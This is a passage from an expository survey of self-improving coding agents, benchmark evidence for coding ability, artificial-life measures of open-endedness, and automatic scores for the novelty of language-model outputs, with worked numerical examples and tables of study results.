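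### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives high-scoring agents more children, on the assumption that better programmers will also be better at reprogramming themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on family trees of agents from completed searches. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between the score used to choose a parent and the best average score among that parent's descendants was 0.285 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The parent's score therefore accounted for only about 8% of the variation in its descendants' best results.

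Their own method scores an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. The score is the clade's total successes divided by the total number of tests it has taken. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks and its children solved 5 of 20, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its children solved 12 of 20. A did better individually, but its clade solved 11 of 30 tasks and B's solved 16 of 30, so B is more likely to become a parent again. The method also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

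Wang and colleagues compared three methods, including an earlier one called SICA, with 800 tests for each. All three started from the same agent, which scored 40% on the Verified sample and 20.3% on Polyglot. SICA ran into repeated errors on Verified after 360 tests.

| Method | Correlation, Verified | Correlation, Polyglot | Final score, Verified | Final score, Polyglot | CPU-hours, Verified | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
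|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.274 | 50.0% | 25.4% | – | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.383 | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1,231 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.626 | 56.7% | 30.5% | 517 | 347 |

The saving in computing time is clearer than the gain in accuracy. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks, and each score has a standard error of more than six points. The correlations also depend on giving more weight to agents with more tests. Without this weighting, the new method's correlation on Verified falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's. Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant, so that the measure would not include the result it was meant to predict. But a clade has usually taken many more tests than a single agent, so its average is less noisy, and noise alone lowers a correlation. Some of the advantage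 may therefore come from having more data and would shrink if every agent took a longer test.

The results still fit Clune's warning about deceptive objectives, since the agent with the best score was often a poor one to build on. But choosing agents by their descendants still relies on the objective, because the search measures those descendants by the benchmark tasks they solve. It also has to produce and test some descendants before it can estimate how promising an agent is.

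In a larger run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used all 500 Verified tasks and raised its agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4% with the small model GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, another selection of SWE-bench tasks, excluding tasks also in Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the original agent, so about two thirds of the gain carried over to tasks the search had never used. A leading agent designed by people scored about the same, 39.6%, with the same language model. Wang and colleagues call this human-level, meaning that the program designs agents as well as people do, not that the agents program as well as people.

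In both earlier Gödel machines, an agent revises its code after studying a single failed task. Liu and colleagues' later Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare the agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from different branches. A change prompted by one failure may suit only that task, whereas a weakness that shows up in two tasks is more likely to matter in a third. With 200 tests each, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised an agent from 68.3% to 78.3% on the Verified sample, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3%. On Polyglot, they reached 93.2% and 77.9% respectively. The Mendel machine's Polyglot agent also improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on the sample of SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on the multilingual version. Liu and colleagues could repeat few runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

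*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task instead of first evolving generations of agents on a benchmark.

### Evidence that coding ability grew

Leaks can't explain most of the rise since 2023. The reports and repairs in SWE-bench were already public when Claude 2 was tested, and it had probably trained on some of them, yet it solved fewer than one task in 50. Larger models memorize more of their training data, but a model that has only partly memorized a repair still has to find the right place in the code and make a change that passes every test.

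Exaggeration by developers can't explain the scores either. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran the current models on its tasks with one simple agent, and Willison welcomed the results because they did not come from the developers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes evaluations that Epoch runs itself on 484 of the 500 tasks, although it now rates the benchmark as flawed. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports reproducing OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. These independent runs rule out invented or selectively reported scores, but they don't rule out memorisation, because a model that has memorised a repair can reproduce it whoever runs the test.

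The launch results for SWE-bench Pro are better evidence, because Scale AI designed it around code that models had not yet seen. The same four models led on both Verified and Pro, whereas we would expect the order to change on new tasks if Verified scores had come mainly from memory. Four models are a small sample, and all of them did much worse on Pro, but they evidently had some ability that did not depend on knowing the old tasks.

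Targeting a benchmark has also worked before. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024), drawing on Raji and colleagues, credits public contests with shared training and test data for advances in speech recognition and machine translation. In those fields the test closely resembled the work people wanted done, so systems that improved on the test usually improved at the work too. SWE-bench comes fairly close to this, since programmers want software that repairs bugs.

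Saxon and colleagues share Raji and colleagues' doubts about broad benchmarks, and recommend that whoever deploys a model should test it for their own particular use, with newly generated cases. Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer, which a court made the airline honour. The airline could have written down its rules, had another model play difficult customers, and checked the chatbot's answers against the rules. A software company could similarly test a model on bugs its own programmers fixed last week.

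OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks from scratch for comparing models, and it favours keeping tasks private. This should reduce leaks, but it makes other faults harder to find. The independent audit of SWE-bench Pro was possible only because the auditor could read the tasks and tests.

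## Artificial life and the attempts to measure open-endedness

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench become less useful over time, and people then have to write new tasks. A process that kept generating tasks automatically would avoid this, but someone would have to check that the tasks were really new. Researchers in artificial life have been working on such a check since the early 1990s. They build simulated worlds in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, to find out whether these worlds keep producing new things. Biological evolution has done so for billions of years, but most simulated worlds eventually stop.

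Artificial life researchers are looking for open-endedness, which *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) roughly defines as "the ability to continuously produce novelty and/or complexity". *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) calls defining and measuring it a grand challenge of the field. Clune's proposal also depends on it, because a search without a final goal needs some other sign that it is still making progress.

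### Evolutionary activity statistics

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed an early measure in 1992, based on the idea that a useful innovation survives. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) gives each component of a world a counter that rises by one each time step the component exists. In a simulation, a component is usually a genotype, the complete genetic code that identical organisms share.

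Suppose a world contains three genotypes that have existed for 10, 4 and 1 steps. Its diversity is 3, and its mean activity is (10 + 4 + 1) / 3 = 5. New activity counts only genotypes that have recently survived long enough to suggest they are useful. The researcher sets a narrow window of ages, adds up the ages that fall inside it, and divides by the diversity. With a window from 3 to 5 steps, only the genotype aged 4 counts, so new activity is 4/3, or about 1.3.

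A genotype can also survive by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a second simulation, the neutral shadow, alongside the main one. Whenever an organism is born or dies in the main simulation, one is born or dies in the shadow, but there the program chooses at random which organism reproduces or dies. They then subtract the shadow's activity from the main simulation's activity. If the shadow's mean activity were 4 in the example, only 1 of the 5 points would count as evidence of adaptation.

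They sort worlds into three classes by their adaptive activity. It is absent if nothing remains after this subtraction, bounded if useful genotypes keep appearing but the number alive at one time stays limited, and unbounded if that number also keeps growing.

Bedau and colleagues tried this on Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters in their genetic code. With almost no mutation, or with mutation at nearly every position, Echo behaved like its shadow. It showed bounded activity when mutation was moderate, agents met often and they needed a fairly large amount of resources to stay alive. No setting produced unbounded activity. The fossil record of roughly the past half billion years showed unbounded activity in two data sets, one of 7,111 families of organisms and the other of 3,358 families of marine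 animals. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system of the time would show it.

The comparison is imperfect. Families of animals are much larger units than genotypes, and the fossils had no shadow, because the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils was already well adapted. Recent rocks also supply more fossils than old ones, which makes diversity seem to grow faster than it did. The definition of "unbounded" is also odd. It requires that the highest diversity so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not shrink towards zero in the long run. A world with √t genotypes after t steps would have 1,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million, and would never stop growing, but it would count as bounded because √t / t shrinks towards zero.

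*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes a more serious weakness. A single unchanging genotype can raise the mean activity for ever, because its counter keeps rising in the real system, whereas in the shadow the genotype soon dies out by chance. Alastair Channon proposed using the median instead, but this fails in the same way if more than half the genotypes merely persist. Dolson and colleagues say it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the most open-ended class without doing anything people would recognise as open-ended.

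### The MODES measures

Dolson and colleagues gave up sorting worlds into open-ended and other kinds, and treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. They measure four of its signs separately: change, novelty, complexity and ecology. (They would like to add a fifth, the merging of individuals into larger ones, as when single cells became animals, but have no measure for it.)

A simpler filter replaces the shadow. The program marks every organism alive at one moment, and offspring inherit the marks. After a set number of generations, the program counts only the original organisms that still have living descendants.

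Suppose genotypes A and B passed the filter last time, and B, C and D pass it now. Change is 2, because C and D were not in the previous set. If C had passed the filter long ago, before A and B, novelty is only 1. Ecology measures how evenly the organisms are spread over the genotypes, using the formula

−Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is each genotype's share. If half of the organisms that pass have genotype B and a quarter each have C and D, ecology is 1.5. If they all had the same genotype, it would be 0. For complexity, the program disables each position in a genotype in turn, counts the positions where this harms the organism, and reports the highest count in the population.

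Dolson and colleagues tested the measures on two systems they already understood. One evolves strings of 20 bits towards higher scores on a fixed but rugged fitness landscape. As expected, complexity rose to its maximum of 20, and by the end novelty had stopped in all but one of the ordinary runs. Penalising strings for resembling one another raised the measures of change and ecology but not novelty, because the population kept returning to strings it had already found.

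The other system, Avida, contains small computer programs that copy themselves. In a world that rewarded only fast copying, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as the programs became more efficient. When the world also rewarded solving logic problems, complexity was still rising at the end of the runs, though novelty gradually declined.

These results suggest that the measures have some construct validity. The differences between them are also informative, because a single score would have hidden that the penalty for resemblance produced change without novelty. But any one of the measures would make a poor target. For example, a designer who wanted more novelty in the bit strings could simply raise the mutation rate. A high rate was the only setting that reliably sustained novelty there, but it did so by letting useless variants survive long enough to pass the filter, and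 it also lowered complexity.

### ANNECS and the endless mazes

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tried to exclude useless novelty with a measure called ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. An obstacle course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, and if a walker later solves it. The first condition excludes challenges that earlier walkers have already mastered, and the second excludes impossible courses, such as one with a wall no walker could climb.

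Enhanced POET also draws the ground with the kind of network that drew Picbreeder's images, whereas the original program described a course by a few numbers. The shapes are far more varied as a result, and nobody can list their features in advance. To judge how different two courses are, the program ranks all the walkers on each course and compares the rankings. With three walkers, it converts the ranks to −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If a course with stumps reverses the order from flat ground, the distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A longer flat course that leaves the order unchanged is at a distance of 0 from the first flat course. On the original type of course, this comparison took about 82% more computation than using hand-picked features, but the researcher does not have to choose a description, as they would for novelty search.

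ANNECS at first rose at a similar rate in the original POET and Enhanced POET. The original's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds of training, while Enhanced POET's was still rising after 60,000, though a little more slowly in the second half. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve. They expect the count to stop rising eventually, because there is a limit to what a walker can physically cross.

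The rising count reflected real difficulty. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. Walkers trained directly, or on ground that gradually rose to its final shape, could solve early courses but did far worse than POET's walkers on the middle and late ones.

However, ANNECS can favour a population of specialists over a single general walker, which makes it awkward as a measure of general intelligence. Once one walker can cross every kind of ground the program can generate, new courses are too easy and the count stops rising. Specialists leave many more courses unsolved, so the count can keep rising for longer. Enhanced POET's walkers tend to be specialists, so part of its high score may come from their failure to generalise.

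Jiang and colleagues object more broadly that novelty is not the same as capability. Their grounding term is meant to exclude endless mazes, which could keep ANNECS rising until the computer ran out of room, if the agent's memory grew along with the mazes. Each new maze would be too hard for all the earlier agents, and the current agent would then solve it, but that agent would have learned only about mazes.

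Their own definition of generality excludes the maze agent because, unless they state otherwise, it covers only tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. But this brings back the problem of choosing tasks, which measures of open-endedness had seemed to avoid.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues try to avoid a list of tasks by defining open-endedness in terms of an observer's predictions. A process produces a sequence of artifacts, which can be anything from pictures to research papers. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts artifact T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. With E for the expected value, the process is

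- novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)];
- learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A process is open-ended for an observer if there are always less predictable artifacts still to come, however much the observer has seen, and if seeing more always makes a given artifact easier to predict.

The simplest example is ℓ(t, T) = T − t.

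| Artifacts seen | Loss for artifact 20 | Loss for artifact 30 | Loss for artifact 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The loss rises along each row, so the process is novel, and it falls down each column, so the process is learnable.

Hughes and colleagues use two imaginary televisions to show why both tests are necessary. One shows random noise whose distribution never changes. Suppose the observer predicts that each frame's brightness will be the average of all frames so far, and the loss is the squared error. If the brightness has a variance of 1, the expected loss after t frames is 1 + 1/t, which is 1.1 after ten frames and 1.01 after a hundred. The observer is learning, but at any given point its expected loss is the same for every future frame, so the television fails the test of novelty.

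On the other television, somebody keeps switching to a new channel with an arbitrary distribution. Each switch can surprise the observer, but earlier channels give no help in predicting later ones, so the television is not learnable. (Strictly, it passes the novelty test only if later channels tend to be harder to predict, for instance because each flickers more wildly than the last.)

The two tests exclude pure noise, but some processes that pass them are hardly more inventive. A drunk man on a long straight road takes a one-metre step every second, forwards or backwards at random. The best guess at his future position is his current position, and the expected squared error after n more steps is n. An observer who predicts his position therefore gets the loss in the table, T − t, and must classify his walk as open-ended.

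Hughes and colleagues could answer that nobody wants to predict the man's position to the metre. Their definition has no separate term for how interesting an artifact is, because they leave this to the observer's choice of loss. In their example, a student reading a laboratory's papers tries to predict the methods and ignores the fonts. But the definition then relies on the observer to pick a loss under which trivial processes fail. The observer makes through the loss the same choice that Jiang and colleagues made with a list of tasks.

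The choice of observer matters just as much. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is open-ended for an expert, who can learn from its surprising moves and then be surprised again. A perfect player who judged AlphaGo by its results against their own play would find nothing new in it. An average player would eventually be unable to learn from its moves. The observer's memory is also limited. Someone who reads increasingly difficult encyclopaedia articles will eventually forget the definition of a derivative, which makes an article on the chain rule harder to follow again.

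The two tests differ in what a finite record can show. It can neither prove nor refute novelty, which depends on whether less predictable artifacts keep appearing after the record ends. Learnability is a claim about every pair of moments, so one clear exception would refute it, but no finite number of successes can establish it. The tester would also need many runs of the same process to estimate expected losses. Hughes and colleagues allow for a limited version, in which a process is open-ended up to some time horizon, such as about a month for AdA. Even then, the last artifact in the record has no successor that could be less predictable, so a tester has to look beyond the horizon or relax the rule. Hughes and colleagues also suggest a weaker form of learnability, in which the loss may occasionally rise.

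Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a ceiling. Other researchers did this for the rising fitness of bacteria that had evolved in a laboratory for tens of thousands of generations, and a curve without a ceiling fitted best. This is better than judging a graph by eye, but it still assumes that the future will follow the same curve. It would have been hard to predict from early data that one of the two versions of POET was about to stall.

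### Systems that outgrow their measures

The artificial life researchers Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argued in 2023 that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. Any measure relies on a model of the system's behaviour. An open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, and the measure will miss what matters most. They recommend studying the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it.

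Stepney and Hickinbotham tried several measures of open-endedness on eight long runs of Stringmol, a simulated chemistry in which strings of code copy one another. Some strings became parasites, which were copied by other strings but copied nothing themselves. The rest evolved defences, and the parasites adapted. The researchers started with general measures, but after seeing particular innovations they had to invent new measures to analyse them.

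Banzhaf and colleagues had already distinguished three kinds of novelty, which they called variation, innovation and emergence, by how much of a model each one changes. In a model of a village market that records the prices of goods, a new price for eggs is variation, which the model already allows for. The first sale of honey is innovation, because the modeller has to add a product. If the villagers start to buy on credit, that is emergence, because the model has no concept of debt. Bedau and colleagues recognised the same difficulty in their own statistics, since somebody must decide what the components are before counting them. They hoped that large innovations would still show up in counts of the old components. A count of cell types, for example, would have jumped when the first multicellular animals appeared.

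Hughes and colleagues reply that their observer is outside the system and keeps learning. When the system does something the observer's model did not allow for, the observer's loss rises, then falls again as it learns. Such behaviour therefore counts as novelty instead of invalidating the measure. They add that the definition becomes objective once an experimenter specifies the observer, because the experimenter can then test how well it predicts the system.

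This works for the observer's predictions but not for the loss, which Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and invent more interesting ones. But if the market's observer counts only errors about prices, buying on credit will affect the loss only through its effect on prices. A loss that covered everything in the village would miss nothing, but most of it would come from details nobody cares about, such as where each egg lay in its basket. Stepney and Hickinbotham addressed this problem by adding new measures as they went along. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, that changes the loss midway, so the earlier and later figures are not comparable.

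Hughes and colleagues also suggest that all reasonable observers, meaning those whose predictions approach Solomonoff induction, might eventually agree. Solomonoff induction weighs explanations much as AIXI does. Such observers would eventually make similar predictions, but they could still disagree about which errors matter. They would also be poor judges of artificial life. Most simulated worlds are deterministic programs, including the part that generates their "random" numbers. An ideal observer would eventually work out the program and predict almost everything it did, so hardly any such world would stay novel for long.

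The reply therefore rebuts the claim that measuring is pointless. A researcher can compare two versions of a system using an agreed observer and loss, as Wang and colleagues did with ANNECS. But the reply does not provide a measure that keeps working whatever the system turns into. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), which studies a simulated world of smoothly moving, lifelike patterns, still describes the definition of open-endedness as debated and calls for more robust measures.

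### Language models as the observer

People are the obvious observers for a process meant to interest them, but they are too slow to judge millions of artifacts, so Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models as judges. OMNI, which Clune, Lehman and Stanley helped to develop in 2023, asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting and uses the answers to decide what an agent should practise next. ASAL, from 2024, similarly uses a vision-language model to judge pictures of simulated worlds, and searches for worlds whose successive states keep looking new.

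A judge inside the search, which Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, differs from an outside observer because the search can select for its approval. Once it does, that approval becomes an objective function and Goodhart's law applies. The grey noise that models published in Earle and colleagues' version of Picbreeder is probably an example. A similar model judging from outside might make the same mistake. Hughes and colleagues also require their observer to learn from what it sees, which many model judges don't do. A language model whose connections stay fixed can take account of earlier artifacts only if they are in its prompt, and a long process will produce more artifacts than the prompt can hold.

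Few researchers have checked such judgements against people's choices. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that exploring agents such as OMNI take their idea of interestingness from a model without comparing it with what people select. The paper makes this comparison for mathematics, using mathematicians' selections. A language model's judgements and features that a program can compute complemented each other, so the model alone had not captured everything that guided the mathematicians.

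A model's judgement may also depend on the wording of the question. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) examines this for research ideas by comparing two prompts, one asking which of two ideas conference reviewers judged to be novel and the other asking which is novel. It describes such evaluations as unstable. If rewording the question changes the verdict, a rise in measured novelty may come from the judge rather than the process being measured.

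Even perfect agreement with people about what is interesting would not show that a model can guide a search beyond human knowledge. Such a search would have to recognise promising directions in fields where people have no intuitions yet, and comparing a model's choices with people's past choices cannot test for that. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) treats something as interesting if it seems likely to help the learner describe its data more briefly later. On this view, what is interesting depends on what the learner already knows, and the paper warns against assuming that current language models have a notion of interestingness that would suit every intelligence.

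## Scoring the novelty of what language models produce

Language models can produce ideas as well as judge them, and researchers have begun to score how new those ideas are. Most researchers start from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's view that an idea is creative only if it is both novel and valuable. A recipe for gravel soup is novel and a recipe for tomato soup is valuable, but neither is creative.

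Boden also distinguished two kinds of novelty. An idea has P-novelty (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who had it, and H-novelty (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. A child who discovers that she can multiply an even number by 5 by halving it and putting a zero on the end has a P-novel idea, but not an H-novel one.

Neither kind of novelty is easy to establish for a language model, because nobody can search all of human history and outsiders don't know what the model was trained on. Researchers therefore use narrower substitutes. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies agents that enter machine-learning competitions. It measures P-novelty by comparing a solution with the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run, and H-novelty by comparing it with the solutions people published for that competition. A textbook method can thus count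 as P-novel the first time an agent uses it in a run.

### Four kinds of automatic score

The most common novelty score is a distance between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two embeddings is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For the lists (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8 and the distance is 0.2. As in novelty search, a text counts as novel if its embedding is far from its neighbours.

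This distance also changes with wording. *GENIE* (2026) measured this effect on 100 stories written by language models. A model rewrote each story to change one feature, such as the plot, or only paraphrased it. The table shows how far each score moved on average, in standard deviations.

| Score | New plot | New setting | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
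| Creativity Index (word sequences not found in other texts) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing had twice as large an effect on embedding distance as a new plot did, although the paper's statistical test treats the effect of paraphrasing as negligible. GENIE avoids this problem by having a model answer questions about each story's plot, setting and other features, and comparing the answers with those for about 3,400 other stories. The test favours GENIE somewhat, because the edits changed the same features that GENIE's questions cover. People checked individual steps, such as whether two answers were similar, but not whether stories with high scores seemed more novel overall.

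Another score, perplexity, measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. It is e raised to the power of the model's average prediction loss. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is 4, and at 1 in 100 it is 100. Gibberish will raise perplexity, and an original thought may raise it too. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five models for solutions to design problems. For one Llama model, the median perplexity was 70 and the mean was 1,803, because a few outputs had extreme values. They treat high perplexity as a fault, while other researchers use it as a sign of novelty.

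A program can also measure the fraction of a solution's concepts that are new. If a solution uses five concepts and two of them did not appear in earlier attempts, it scores 0.4. The program must recognise the same concept under different names, or an agent could raise its score by changing its vocabulary.

A language model can also judge novelty, given the earlier work and a marking scheme in its prompt. A capable model can often tell a new method from a new description of an old one. But it may lack the knowledge of the field needed to recognise an old idea, and it may hedge by giving everything similar marks.

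### How well the scores agree with people

Bhushan and colleagues had three trained annotators rate the novelty of 300 attempts by agents, from 0 for routine to 4 for transformational. Changing the learning rate, which controls how large each training step is, counted as routine. The annotators compared each attempt only with earlier ones in the same run. The table gives the rank correlation with their ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

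| Score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.54 |
| Embedding distance to the nearest earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| Average embedding distance to all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Share of new concepts | 0.51 |

The details of the calculation matter a good deal. Another score based on the same embeddings, which measured the cost of adding an attempt to a graph of similar attempts, had a correlation of −0.33.

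Agreement between model and human judges was much worse when the humans were scientists judging what is new in their field. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 26 language models propose hypotheses for research puzzles taken from recent papers. The scientists who wrote those papers rated the hypotheses, with 6,749 of them returning 25,139 sets of ratings. No model acting as judge correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty or any other quality.

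Bao and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could pick which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. Perplexity, embedding distance and counts of new word sequences all performed close to chance, which is 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which could search the web, was right in 43% of cases. The model judges gave nearly everything marks in the upper middle of the scale, and urging them to use extreme marks barely helped.

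Judging novelty required different knowledge in the two studies. In a competition run, the judge has every earlier attempt in its prompt and can compare the new one with them. To recognise a new hypothesis in cell biology, it would have to know what cell biologists already believe, including much that they never write down. The scientists also rated hypotheses as less novel the more these resembled the scientists' own hypotheses, which a judge usually hadn't seen.

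Training on the scientists' ratings improved the results. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which hypothesis a scientist would prefer on each quality. It correctly predicted novelty preferences for 69% of unseen pairs in biology and 64% in social science. They calculated that conference reviewers agree with one another on about 61% of pairs of papers, but this is only a rough comparison because the reviewers were judging whole papers, mostly in other fields.

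### Artificial Hivemind

Novelty scores are also the basis for the claim that language models all have much the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, selected from real chatbot conversations. It reports detailed results for 25 models, which each answered every request 50 times at settings that allow a lot of randomness.

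They then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Randomly paired answers to different requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of the Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

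That last comparison overstates how alike the models are, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the original comparison suggests. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that the random pairs are only a guide to the scale.

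Counting the ideas themselves gives clearer evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4% and a pickpocket in 16.4%, with some answers offering several metaphors. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups, rivers and weavers, but weavers appeared in only 13.6% of the new answers. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

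When four out of five answers compare time to a river, there is still very little variety. Finding out whether people would give more varied answers would require asking several hundred of them for a metaphor about time, which neither study did. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured diversity, so the models could give more varied answers than they did by default.

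Bao and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by comparing groups of models on the same research puzzles. Non-reasoning models proposed hypotheses very similar to one another, while reasoning models covered a wider range. However, every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that one thing has no effect on another. Embedding distance would probably miss this gap, because adding "no" reverses a hypothesis but changes few of its words.

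### Novelty in machine-learning research

Machine learning research is convenient for studying both of Boden's conditions, because a program can measure whether an idea works. Bhushan and colleagues gave agents ten competitions from the website Kaggle. Each run allowed up to eight hours and ten working solutions. To score H-novelty, a program first searched the solutions people had published for each competition, which numbered from 877 to 3,747, and found those most similar to the agent's. GPT-5 then rated how much the agent's solution differed from them on a scale of 0 to 4.

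Solutions by an agent using GPT-5 had an average novelty score of 1.42. People's medal-winning solutions submitted after the competitions averaged 0.74 for gold, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze, so people's more novel solutions tended to be better. The agent's solutions were more novel on average than the gold-medal ones, but only 21% of its runs did well enough for any medal.

To check whether the agent was just going off topic, Bhushan and colleagues scored solutions written for a different kind of competition, such as an image-recognition program entered in a contest about tables of numbers. These averaged 2.39, well above the agent's 1.42, which suggests that the agent's solutions were at least relevant. But it also means that ranking by this score alone would put solutions to the wrong problem first. The comparison with human ratings had covered only P-novelty, so it doesn't show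 whether people would agree with the H-novelty scores.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, followed six models through 100 rounds of research each. In every round, the model proposed a change to a program that trains a small language model. If the change improved the result, it stayed in the program, and otherwise the next round started from the previous version. Zhao and colleagues calculated the percentage of rounds that met each of four conditions:

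| Model | Choice of variables was new | Exact change was new | Change improved the result | No outside source credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 96% | 22% | 90% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 42% | 96% | 24% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 91% | 24% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 39% | 90% | 23% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31% | 84% | 23% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 96% | 28% | – |

The columns for new variables and new exact changes both measure P-novelty, but their scores can differ widely. A model that tried 100 different learning rates would score 100% for new exact changes and 1% for new variables. GPT-5.5 came closest to this pattern. It shared first place for new exact changes and came last for new variables, and at one point it adjusted the same variables 13 times in a row.

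The last column is meant to measure H-novelty, but it only shows whether the model's reasoning credited the idea to a particular source. By this standard, a student who copies from a book without a footnote has had an H-novel idea. (Claude and GPT have no score because their developers don't release the full reasoning.)

Models that tried more new variables tended to improve the program more, with a correlation of 0.788. With only six models, this could still be chance (p = 0.063). Changes to new variables made up 37% of the rounds and 63% of the total improvement. This may be partly because models are most likely to try new variables early on, when easy improvements remain. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether pushing a model to explore more would improve its results.

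Bhushan and colleagues found almost no connection between changes in P-novelty and changes in performance from one attempt to the next. Both findings could be true if a new direction rarely improves performance immediately but helps over a whole run, as would follow from Clune's argument about stepping stones. But the studies used different tasks and measures of novelty, so this is only one possible explanation.

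### Multiplying quality by novelty

Creativity requires both novelty and value, so it seems natural to multiply the two. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,859 programming problems. Some combine tasks from different fields, and others forbid techniques that an earlier solution used. Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. Novelty is the sum of two distances from reference solutions, one based on embeddings (from 0 to 2) and one based on the share of four-character strings the programs don't have in common (from 0 to 1). The creativity score is the average of quality times novelty.

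Suppose one model writes ordinary programs that work 90% of the time, and another writes unusual programs that work 40% of the time. The distances below are made up and, for simplicity, don't depend on whether a program works.

| | Ordinary | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Four-character distance | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Success rate × embedding distance | 0.09 | 0.16 |
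| Success rate × sum of both distances | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The unusual programs score higher than the ordinary ones only if they are more than 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as novel. They are four times as novel when novelty means embedding distance alone, so they score higher. Adding the second distance reduces that ratio to 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.9, so the ordinary programs then score higher.

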